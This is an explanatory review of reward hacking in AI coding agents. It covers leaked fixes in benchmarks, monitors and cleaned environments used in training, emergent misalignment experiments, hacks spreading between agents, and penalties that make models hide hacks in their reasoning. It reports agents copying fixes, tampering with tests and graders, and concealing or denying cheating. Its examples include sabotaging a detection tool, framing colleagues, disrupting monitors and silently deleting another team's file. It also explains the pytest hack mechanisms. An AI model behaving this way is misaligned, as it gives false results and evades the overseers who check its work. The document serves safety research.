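*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement-learning run at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Over one weekend, the SWE-Bench Pro score of its Laguna M.1 model rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected reward hacking.

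Comparing benchmarks worked well here because a real gain in repair skill should also appear on similar tasks. It would have worked less well if the other benchmarks had leaked in the same way. The team later found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench, in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's containers and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual.

This happened because SWE-Bench Pro's containers still held each project's later history, and the agent searched it for a change that matched the bug report. In one trajectory, it found the developers' fix, identified it as exactly what it needed, and read the whole patch.

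The team removed the later history, so agents could no longer get the fix from it. When staff read more trajectories, they found agents trying to get the fix from GitHub instead. Blocking GitHub worked for SWE-bench and related benchmarks, whose bugs come from public projects. But it was awkward because the benchmark software needs GitHub to install libraries, and an agent can have a good reason to read the source code of a library that the project uses.

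With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and software package registries, not always successfully. Poolside couldn't turn off web access because some benchmark tasks require it. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, involves downloading a video of the text adventure Zork and extracting the player's moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the moves instead. Adams and colleagues conclude that no benchmark design can stop agents from looking up answers while they have network access, since a copy of the answer will always exist somewhere.

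The team also added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the project's history. This measurably reduced copying but did not stop it. Adams and colleagues explain that the effect depends on how well the agent follows instructions, and they tested it on a checkpoint especially prone to copying. The developers of Harbor, a program for running such benchmarks, saw drastic drops from a similar instruction on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

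Another reason to expect limited results from instructions alone is that a reward based only on tests doesn't penalize agents for ignoring them. An agent that copies the fix gets as much reward as one that obeys and repairs the bug, and more than one that obeys and fails. Poolside's team sees the instruction partly as a basis for penalties, because it is fair to penalize an agent for breaking a rule it was given.

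A trainer has to detect copying to penalize it. In Poolside's early trials, judging models were highly effective at flagging particular kinds of copying, but they can only catch kinds that someone has already described. The team therefore keeps reading samples of trajectories, with help from review agents that found some of the channels described above. Poolside's post gives no detection rates.

### Qwen's behaviour monitor

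The Qwen Team had already removed later history from its training tasks and cut network access where a task didn't need it, but this was not enough. When certain GitHub actions were blocked, Qwen's agents tried other commands, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI safety organization MIRI.

To see which suspicious behaviours went with success, the team had an automated reviewer classify trajectories from a Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks. These are the results in *The Verification Horizon*:

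| Behaviour | Share of trajectories | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
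| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two behaviours were associated with above-average success. The team takes this as a sign that cleaning the environments had removed much of the benefit of searching the history or tampering with tests, but not the benefit of actively seeking the solution.

Bug difficulty may distort these correlations. If agents search mainly when they are stuck, they will search mostly on hard bugs, which lowers the average resolve rate even if each search improves the odds. The overall correlation between retrieving the solution and passing is also very weak, at 0.054, because so few trajectories retrieved it. Those that did made up about 5% of all passing trajectories. But reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common if it keeps earning rewards.

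The team therefore added a monitor to the training loop. For each trajectory, the monitor logs the agent's commands, network accesses, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. It checks this log against a list of patterns, such as opening the original pull request or a page that displays the merged patch. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it points to and how to respond.

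When a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern, the training program applies a token-level penalty. In principle, this can make the lookup less likely while discouraging the useful steps around it less. The team doesn't publish the size of the penalty.

A fixed list would soon be out of date, because an improving policy can find new channels. After each training interval, the team samples trajectories from the current policy, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent checks them for new shortcuts. If one recurs, the team adds it to the list before the next round.

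The team then compared a Qwen-Turbo model trained with the monitor and one trained without it. These are averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, with the last row added here as the sum of the two before it:

| Measure | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered it ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
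| Passed, in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the behaviours it targeted, which had appeared in more than half of the unmonitored model's trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. The ordinary benchmark score fell by almost eight points, so a team that looked only at test results would have preferred the model that copied. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high during training while the clean rate fell sharply towards the end.

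### Who decides what is clean

The same monitor sets the penalty and determines which passes count as clean, so a policy can raise its clean score either by no longer copying or by copying in ways the monitor misses. The regular updates make the second harder, but the reviewer that proposes new patterns is also a model and may miss the same copying.

The monitor can also be too strict. If an agent searches for the original pull request, finds nothing and then repairs the bug on its own, the monitor still counts that pass as hacked. The unmonitored model's real success rate therefore lies somewhere between 40.22%, if every flagged pass depended on a copied fix, and 68.79%, if none did. Even if all of the monitored model's clean passes are genuine repairs, the effect on repair ability could range from a gain of 20 points to a loss of about eight.

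The published averages imply that, among attempts that did not trigger the monitor, the unmonitored model passed about 65% and the monitored model about 61%. The monitored model's higher clean score therefore comes from having many more unflagged attempts, not from succeeding more often in them. This could still be a real improvement. If the unmonitored model copied fixes mainly on hard bugs, its unflagged attempts were mostly on easier ones, while the monitored model had to repair the hard bugs too.

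If both models were tested in sealed containers, with no network access or later history, neither could copy the fix, so the comparison would not depend on the monitor's definition of clean. People could also read a sample of the passes the monitor marked clean, without knowing which model produced them. *The Verification Horizon* reports neither test, so its results are much better evidence that the monitor suppressed known shortcuts than that the model became better at debugging.

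### MiMo-V2.6: cleaning the tasks

Xiaomi's language-model team found the same kind of copying in its own models. In one example from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an agent assigned to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the corrected code there. In other examples, the agent copied files from the project's current version or read the discussion of the original fix.

The team's countermeasures began before reinforcement learning. It took cases of copying from early experiments and had the model review its faulty reasoning, rewrite the step where it went wrong and continue from the bug report. It added these corrected trajectories to the training data, with the original error still visible alongside the better choice. The team reports an improvement but gives no figure.

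The team also cleaned the task environments by removing later history, build logs, leftover patches, compiled copies of the project and caches that might contain the solution, including caches outside the repository. It kept the libraries needed to rebuild the program offline. It also restricted network access to published fixes and newer releases, and told the agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

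A separate "hack agent" then attacked the cleaned environments. It started with the tricks from early experiments and found many that the team had never seen in training. It found more after each round of repairs, and the team kept repairing until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. Unlike Qwen's monitor, this process can close a leak before the policy has received any reward from it.

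During training, a grading agent compared the 16 attempts at each task. If it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or external answer, it set that attempt's reward to 0 and recalculated the group's advantages. In this part of the training, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, not divided by the standard deviation. For example, if four of the 16 attempts pass and one of them copied the fix, test results alone give each passing attempt an advantage of 1 − 4/16 = +0.75. After the correction, the other three passing attempts each have 1 − 3/16 = +0.81, and the copied one has −0.19, the same as a failed attempt.

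The grading agent also gives more credit to better-written patches among those that pass honestly. When the team audited policies trained without it, they found more and more code that concealed errors, relaxed validation or added speculative workarounds. This is a milder version of what LinkedIn's agent did when it removed validation code.

Confirmed copying stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training. Each update used about 25,000 trajectories, so if the figure covers the whole batch, a rate of 1% would mean about 250 copied attempts per update. The 2% figure also has the same problem as Qwen's clean score, because it leaves out any copying that the grading agent failed to confirm.

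An outside check by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, was much less reassuring. In the title of a 2026 post, it stated that two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). This doesn't directly contradict Xiaomi's 2%, because Vals AI's figure concerns tasks that contain a leak, while Xiaomi counted trajectories that used one. A well-trained policy might ignore most leaks. The two figures may also cover different tasks, since Xiaomi released a set of environments for other researchers, which an outside company could examine more easily than those used in the main training run.

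The two-thirds figure is harder to reconcile with the hack agent's final result. If both concern the same environments, the hack agent stopped finding leaks long before they were gone. How much a failed attack reveals depends on the attacker's skill. The results of Rajan's audit also depended on the attacker, as a newer Claude model found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as an older one. If the released environments leak, other teams that train on them may teach their own models to copy, even if MiMo-V2.6 behaved well.

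### Searching where there is nothing to find

Gui's own study tested whether models look for the fix even when it isn't there. The 20 tasks involved the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM, all large open-source projects. They came from a private training pipeline and were not in the public benchmarks. Gui chose tasks on which repeated attempts had earned very different rewards, a sign that the tasks were close to the limit of what models could do.

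The containers had no network connection and no project history from after the task's starting point. The agent could read files and propose a repair but could not edit the code. Nine models attempted each task three times. Gui classified their attempts to find the answer by how far they went beyond ordinary engineering. Looking for changes made after the starting point was the mildest category. Searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes was more serious, and searching the rest of the disk or testing the limits of the container was the most serious. Gui counted browsing the project's history with routine commands as honest, as well as remembering a fix from training.

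Nearly every model tried to look up the answer. At least one model did so on every task except two trivial ones, which were correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Typically, the model first made an honest attempt at the task and started searching when it got stuck.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looked for an existing fix while trying to repair a fault in the Linux kernel's networking code. It reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, and that whoever built the task might have left the fix in the project's history. It searched the history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to planning its own repair. Its reasoning describes one of these searches as another way "to get the answer", which makes the purpose of that search clear. Other actions that Gui counts are more ambiguous. For example, a programmer working on the kernel could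 have an ordinary reason to list the system's installed source files.

Of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash showed at least one of the listed behaviours on nine, MiMo-V2.6-Flash on four, and Kimi K2.7 Code on one. Kimi inspected the installed packages while working on a fault in FFmpeg's build set-up. Gui regards that as ordinary engineering, since the task was about how the build finds its libraries. These counts combine three runs per task, so they don't show how often a model searched in any one run.

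Claude Opus 4.8 also inspected packages on the build task and did nothing else on Gui's list in 60 runs. If the runs were independent, a true rate above about 5% for the other behaviors would be unlikely. But runs on the same task are not independent, and counting only the 20 tasks raises that limit to about 14%. The result may also depend on the setting. In Cursor's audit of benchmark scores, an auditing model reviewed 731 Opus 4.8 trajectories and found that Opus had retrieved the fix in most of its successful repairs. MIRI also cites tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another benchmark. Gui's result is therefore good evidence about Opus 4.8 in this sealed environment, but weak evidence that Claude models no longer look for answers.

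Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer. The traces fit this explanation, since different models used similar sequences of commands and kept searching where it brought no benefit. Reports from developers also make it plausible. Qwen's unmonitored policy relied more on shortcuts as training continued, and DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) describes a similar finding in a paper by DeepSeek's founder, Wen-Feng Liang.

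But Gui tested only finished models, without comparing them with versions from before reinforcement learning or examining their training environments. The habit could also have come from ordinary training text, in which programmers often describe checking a project's history or a newer release for a fix. The read-only environment may have encouraged it too, because an agent that can't change the code can do little except read and search.

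The difference between Claude and the other models doesn't settle the question. Claude's developers may have trained it in cleaner environments, penalized searching or taught it to follow the purpose of a task more closely. Claude may also have got stuck less often. For a direct test, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same bugs, one with leaks and one without, and then put both in Gui's sealed environment. If only the copy trained with leaks searched, that would be strong evidence for Gui's explanation.

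### When looking things up is engineering

When fixing a live bug, it is good practice to check whether someone has already fixed it. If a newer release of a library corrects the fault, upgrading may be the best repair. LinkedIn's deployed system retrieves fixes for similar errors before its agent writes a patch. A policy that had learned never to search would be worse at fixing live bugs.

In 2025, the US standards agency NIST defined cheating on evaluations by the evaluator's intent. A solution that the evaluator didn't intend can spoil a measurement even if the model broke no explicit rule and couldn't have known that the solution was unintended. The same reasoning applies to training, where old bugs serve as practice for bugs that nobody has fixed. An agent that copies the existing patch doesn't get that practice, even if its instructions allowed it to search.

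This suggests checking whether the source would have been available to someone facing the bug before anyone had fixed it. For the invoice bug, Python's documentation on division and the same program's code for laying out thumbnails would have been available, but the pull request that corrected the page count would not. Gui's definition is similar, since it covers information from after the task's starting point and information that contains the answer.

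Some of Poolside's cases are harder to judge. On a Terminal-Bench task to reconstruct an image-rendering program, an agent searched for similar problems and found a small renderer on an author's website that had inspired the task, though the task didn't copy it directly. Adams and colleagues say this can't be dismissed as cheating, because recognizing that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. They list another agent's attempt to download an old release of the astronomy library astropy as a search for a reference solution, but comparing a faulty function with an older version is also a standard way to diagnose a regression.

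Remembered fixes are also hard to classify. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the fault and tried to download their code. The attempted download counts as cheating, but Gui would have counted it as honest if the model had written out the code from memory. That is a reasonable way to judge the agent's conduct, since it can't choose what it has memorized, but writing out a remembered fix gives it no more practice in debugging than copying one.

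Clearer instructions can resolve some of these disputes. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was told that a chess game would measure its ability while a chess engine was available on the same system. Astra used the engine in all 20 games. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out from its own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra did not use the engine in any of five further games. Some apparent cheating may be a reasonable reading of a vague request. Vagueness can't explain all of it, because Poolside's checkpoint kept copying after it was explicitly told not to.

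Even when looking for a fix is legitimate, an agent shouldn't have unlimited access. Gui notes that on a developer's own computer, a search of the whole disk could reach personal files, other projects and passwords. The agent should also disclose where its solution came from. Astra, for example, won 19 of its first 20 games and drew the other, but its final output didn't mention the engine. A developer who knows that a patch came from another project can check its licence and whether it suits this version of the code.

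## Does cheating on coding tasks spread to other behaviour?

When a debugging agent copies a fix or weakens a test, the immediate damage is one bad repair. Rewarding that behaviour would do much more damage if it also made the model less honest in work unrelated to debugging. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in 2025 that this can happen. Later experiments on other models have reliably reproduced the cheating, but have reproduced the wider effects only sometimes.

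### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. Three hacks could pass the tests without any progress on the problem. Suppose a test checks that an invoicing program makes three pages for 101 invoices. The submitted code can exit with the success code before pytest records a failure. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything, including 3. Or it can add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

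A model can't earn a reward for a hack it never tries, so the team gave the model information about these three hacks. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described them. In the other, the prompts did not mention the hacks, but the team first trained the model on invented documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The coding tasks had not rewarded any of these other behaviours. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

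After safety training on ordinary chat conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. Another method, inoculation prompting, changed a single line of the prompt to tell the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks.

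That result is the best evidence for the team's explanation. In the text that models learn from, people who cheat against instructions often lie and do harm as well. An update that makes forbidden cheating more likely may therefore make these other traits more likely too. If the prompt permits the hack, using it is just following instructions, so the same reward for the same code no longer favours a bad character. For a debugging agent, though, inoculation is only a partial fix, because the policy still learns to beat the test instead of repairing the bug.

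### Hacks supplied in advance

Ordinary training can produce the cheating, since the agents at LinkedIn, Poolside and Qwen found shortcuts without being given them. It is less clear that ordinary training would produce the wider effects, because Anthropic gave its model the hacks. Documents about reward hacking could teach a model to see several unrelated tricks as one bad trait before it has used any of them.

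In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They used the same three hacks, about 70,000 invented documents, competition programming problems and four open models. As a control, they trained copies of the models the same way but with the hacks disabled. They had a judging model flag only clearly malicious, deceptive or power-seeking answers, because the original grading had counted gibberish and confusion from small models as misalignment.

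When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, although the prompt also told them not to. From the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. These are some of the highest misalignment rates among the models that cheated:

| Model | Source of the hacks | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
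|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4.0% | 18.0% |

The effect was uneven across behaviours. In the first Olmo 7B run, the six rates averaged 12.8%, but framing a colleague accounted for 65 of the 77 points in total. That model's control copy had also become slightly more misaligned, so it is less certain how much of the average was due to cheating. The increase was clearer for Olmo 32B.

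Golechha and colleagues also found support for the objection about the documents. Training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Some of the misalignment in such experiments may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from rewards for cheating. Inoculation prompting had a less clear effect than in Anthropic's experiment. Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six instructions the team tried, and it learned fastest when instructed to cheat.

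Without the documents or the hints, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, on a varied set of vulnerable coding tasks. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with one that always reports success. Both models then cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before training. Both models can become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so immunity to misalignment does not explain their low scores.

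These tasks also required many different hacks, while three were enough for the AISI and Anthropic models. Using the same three hacks on every task may teach a policy that it is a cheater, whereas needing a new one each time may teach it only the hacks. No experiment has yet varied the documents and the number of hacks separately, so either could explain the difference.

Cheating spreads more easily from one hack to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some of which the researchers kept out of training. After fine-tuning on the others, GPT-OSS models used the unseen exploits more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked. This is the more immediate risk for a company that trains debugging agents, because closing the loopholes an agent has already used would not remove its tendency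 to try new ones.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that research Anthropic published in August 2026 again linked cheating learned in training to more serious misalignment later.

### From one agent to another

An agent can also pick up a hack by reading another agent's code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard competition problems. The models first read documents about the same three hacks, then went through 500 steps of GRPO, which rewarded them for passing tests that the hacks could beat.

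A submission counted as a hack if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check, which ran the code outside pytest and compared its answers as text. This definition excludes programs with hard-coded answers and correct programs that also contain an unnecessary hack.

The team then showed passing code from two of the trained models to 14 models that had not been through this training. The examples came from other problems, so the readers could copy the method but not the answer. One source model mostly used the pytest configuration file and the other mostly used the early exit. These are the shares of the readers' own submissions that contained a confirmed hack:

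| Model reading the code | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A hack can therefore spread from small models to much stronger ones. The configuration-file hack spread more easily than the exit command, probably because it looks like ordinary test set-up, while a bare exit command has no obvious place in a solution. Some models with low rates may not have understood the hack, though this is unlikely for GPT-5.5.

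GPT-5.5's low rate applies only to first attempts. After seeing ten configuration-file examples, it produced a hack in about 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it received the error messages. Debugging agents also retry after seeing error messages, so testing only first attempts could miss much of their cheating.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack should keep spreading after the original source has gone. Each coder sees $k$ passing submissions from the coder before it. If only a small fraction $x_t$ of those submissions contains hacks, the fraction in the next round is approximately

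$$x_{t+1} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\, x_t$$

where $\theta_1$ is the chance that a coder adopts the hack after seeing one hacked example, and $u_0$ is its chance of passing when it sees none. Take $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$. On easy problems with $u_0 = 0.8$, the factor is 0.625, so a 4% share of hacks falls to 2.5%. On hard problems with $u_0 = 0.25$, the factor is 2 and the share doubles to 8%. The hack spreads on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

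Gemini 3.1 Pro showed this growth with the early-exit hack on hard problems. As the hack passed from one copy of the model to the next, comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive. Hacks also spread through written plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced hacks on up to 20.2% of problems when it implemented plans from a source model trained only as a coder, compared with at most 1.0% when the plans came from an untrained planner.

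Exposure to cheating also has a strong effect when the source has not been specially trained. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the others.

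This copying depends on text in the agent's input and doesn't change the model's weights, so an agent that starts afresh should lose the habit. However, the habit can last if the text is stored. MemRL ranks notes by the rewards that followed their use, so a note containing a working hack would rank highly. A company that trains a model on successful trajectories from a team of agents could also train a copied hack into the model's weights.

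Faisal describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were meant to work on the benchmark in isolation.

Code review reduces the spread. In Meta's experiments, asking the coder to check its own work lowered the hack rate for every model, but rarely to zero. A separate reviewing model blocked most hacks, although the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so a reviewer in a debugging system should judge the patch before it sees the test result.

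### Penalizing the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) showed that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could catch reward hacking by reading a stronger model's written reasoning. This can work far better than checking only actions and outputs. But if training gives a lower reward to any attempt whose reasoning mentions a hack, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. The paper found that such penalties can make models hide their intentions.

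Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, separate from any released model, in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that hacking-related words fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

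The 61% is a drop in hacking-related words, not in the number of hacks the model disclosed. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1), while disclosed hacks fell by only about 10%. A team that tracked hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement even though cheating had increased.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though this compares only two runs. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), which quotes these results, adds that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models can. The effect may therefore vary between developers.

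Reasoning can also become less open without a direct penalty. In the Meta experiments, two of the four trained models left out or disguised about 30% of their hacks, and the other two nearly all of them. One model could still identify the three mechanisms as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a common training penalty for drifting too far from the starting model contributes to this. With a higher penalty, their models more often reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted a hack, possibly because the penalty discourages unusual reasoning while the test reward still favours the hack.

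Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

Google uses its accident to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. It is safer to penalize a debugging agent's commands and patch, which are what Qwen's behaviour monitor checks. But these penalties can still affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the patch. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that penalizing disclosure in a model's final output can also make its reasoning less open. Trainers who penalize patches therefore need to check whether the reasoning still describes what the agent does.

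### Comparing finished models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a cache that several teams share. One model deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

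| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and rarely cheats, so building a capable agent does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

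A model that rarely copies hacks in these scenarios may still cheat elsewhere. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt in the Meta study, but it tried to cheat in 11.4% of 475 runs on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, which copied hacks very readily in the Meta study, tried to cheat less often on AISI's tasks, in 9.1% of runs. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports these rates and AISI's view that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable it is.

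Gray Swan's cheating rates are consistent with that view but don't show which part of training is responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon come from the same company and their rates differ by almost 55 points, but the models may also differ in size, data, reward design and safety training. Nor do the rates measure whether cheating led to other misbehaviour. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require a controlled training comparison, which Gui's study of agents searching for fixes also lacked.

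## How well the training carries over to new codebases

A controlled training comparison can also test whether training an agent on one set of bugs makes it better at repairing code it has never worked on. Most of the scores in earlier sections come from public projects, and much of that code is in the huge body of text that models learn from during pretraining, the early stage of their training. A company with a private codebase needs to know how much of the gain would remain on its own code.

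### What counts as new

Suppose an agent has trained on bugs in the invoicing program and ten other Python projects. A test can then be new to it in several ways:

| What is new | Example | What is still familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The bug | A time-zone fault in the invoicing program | The project's files, conventions and test commands |
| The project | A Python library outside the training set | The language and the harness |
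| The language | A web server written in Go | The harness and general methods, such as reproducing a bug first |
| The date | A bug reported after the model finished training | Often the project, but not the fix |
| The owner | A company's private code | The language and public libraries |
| The harness | The same bug with different tools | The code |

Most tests mix several of these. For example, 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the Django project (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*). Even if an agent never trained on Django bugs, its pretraining data probably included Django's code.

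Researchers can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by testing a model before and after it, in the same harness, on projects kept out of the training tasks. Both versions share the same pretraining, so fixes memorized there raise both scores and mostly don't affect the difference between them. They may still affect it somewhat, because reinforcement learning can also make a model better at recalling a fix or looking it up.

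*FC-SWE* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,518 tasks from ten projects, none of them in SWE-bench Verified, and tested it on that benchmark in a different harness. But it chose which checkpoint to report partly by score on 100 of the 500 test tasks, which tends to inflate the result.

Cursor's figures for Composer 2 don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 61.3% and Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, scored 36.0%, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Cursor had also given the model further pretraining on code, so the 25-point gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in its own developer's tests. Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness, so most of its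 8.6-point lead there could come from greater familiarity with the tools.

### Gains outside the training tasks

The most detailed before-and-after comparison comes from the training-data company Surge AI. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 of the company's tasks. Of these, 1,000 were changes to real codebases and 700 were command-line jobs. Training used a close relative of GRPO with eight attempts per task, and this reward:

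$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{a pass-to-pass test fails} \\ \text{share of target checks passed} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A patch that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks an old feature scores 0. Partial credit lets the model learn from a group of attempts even when none fully succeeds. Only the new requirements count towards partial credit, so a patch that changes nothing scores 0.

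The model improved on all six benchmarks that the team tried:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairs in 11 projects | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | New features in 91 projects | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line jobs | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
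| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revised version of the same jobs | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Whole systems, built over hours | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The pooled gain across the benchmarks is too large to be due to chance. The gain on DeepSWE is especially useful evidence because the benchmark appeared after Surge had collected its training data and consists of original features in five languages, not bugs with a published fix. The starting model's score of 31.0% comes from a public leaderboard. The team's own test gave 26.5%, so the improvement may be larger than the table shows.

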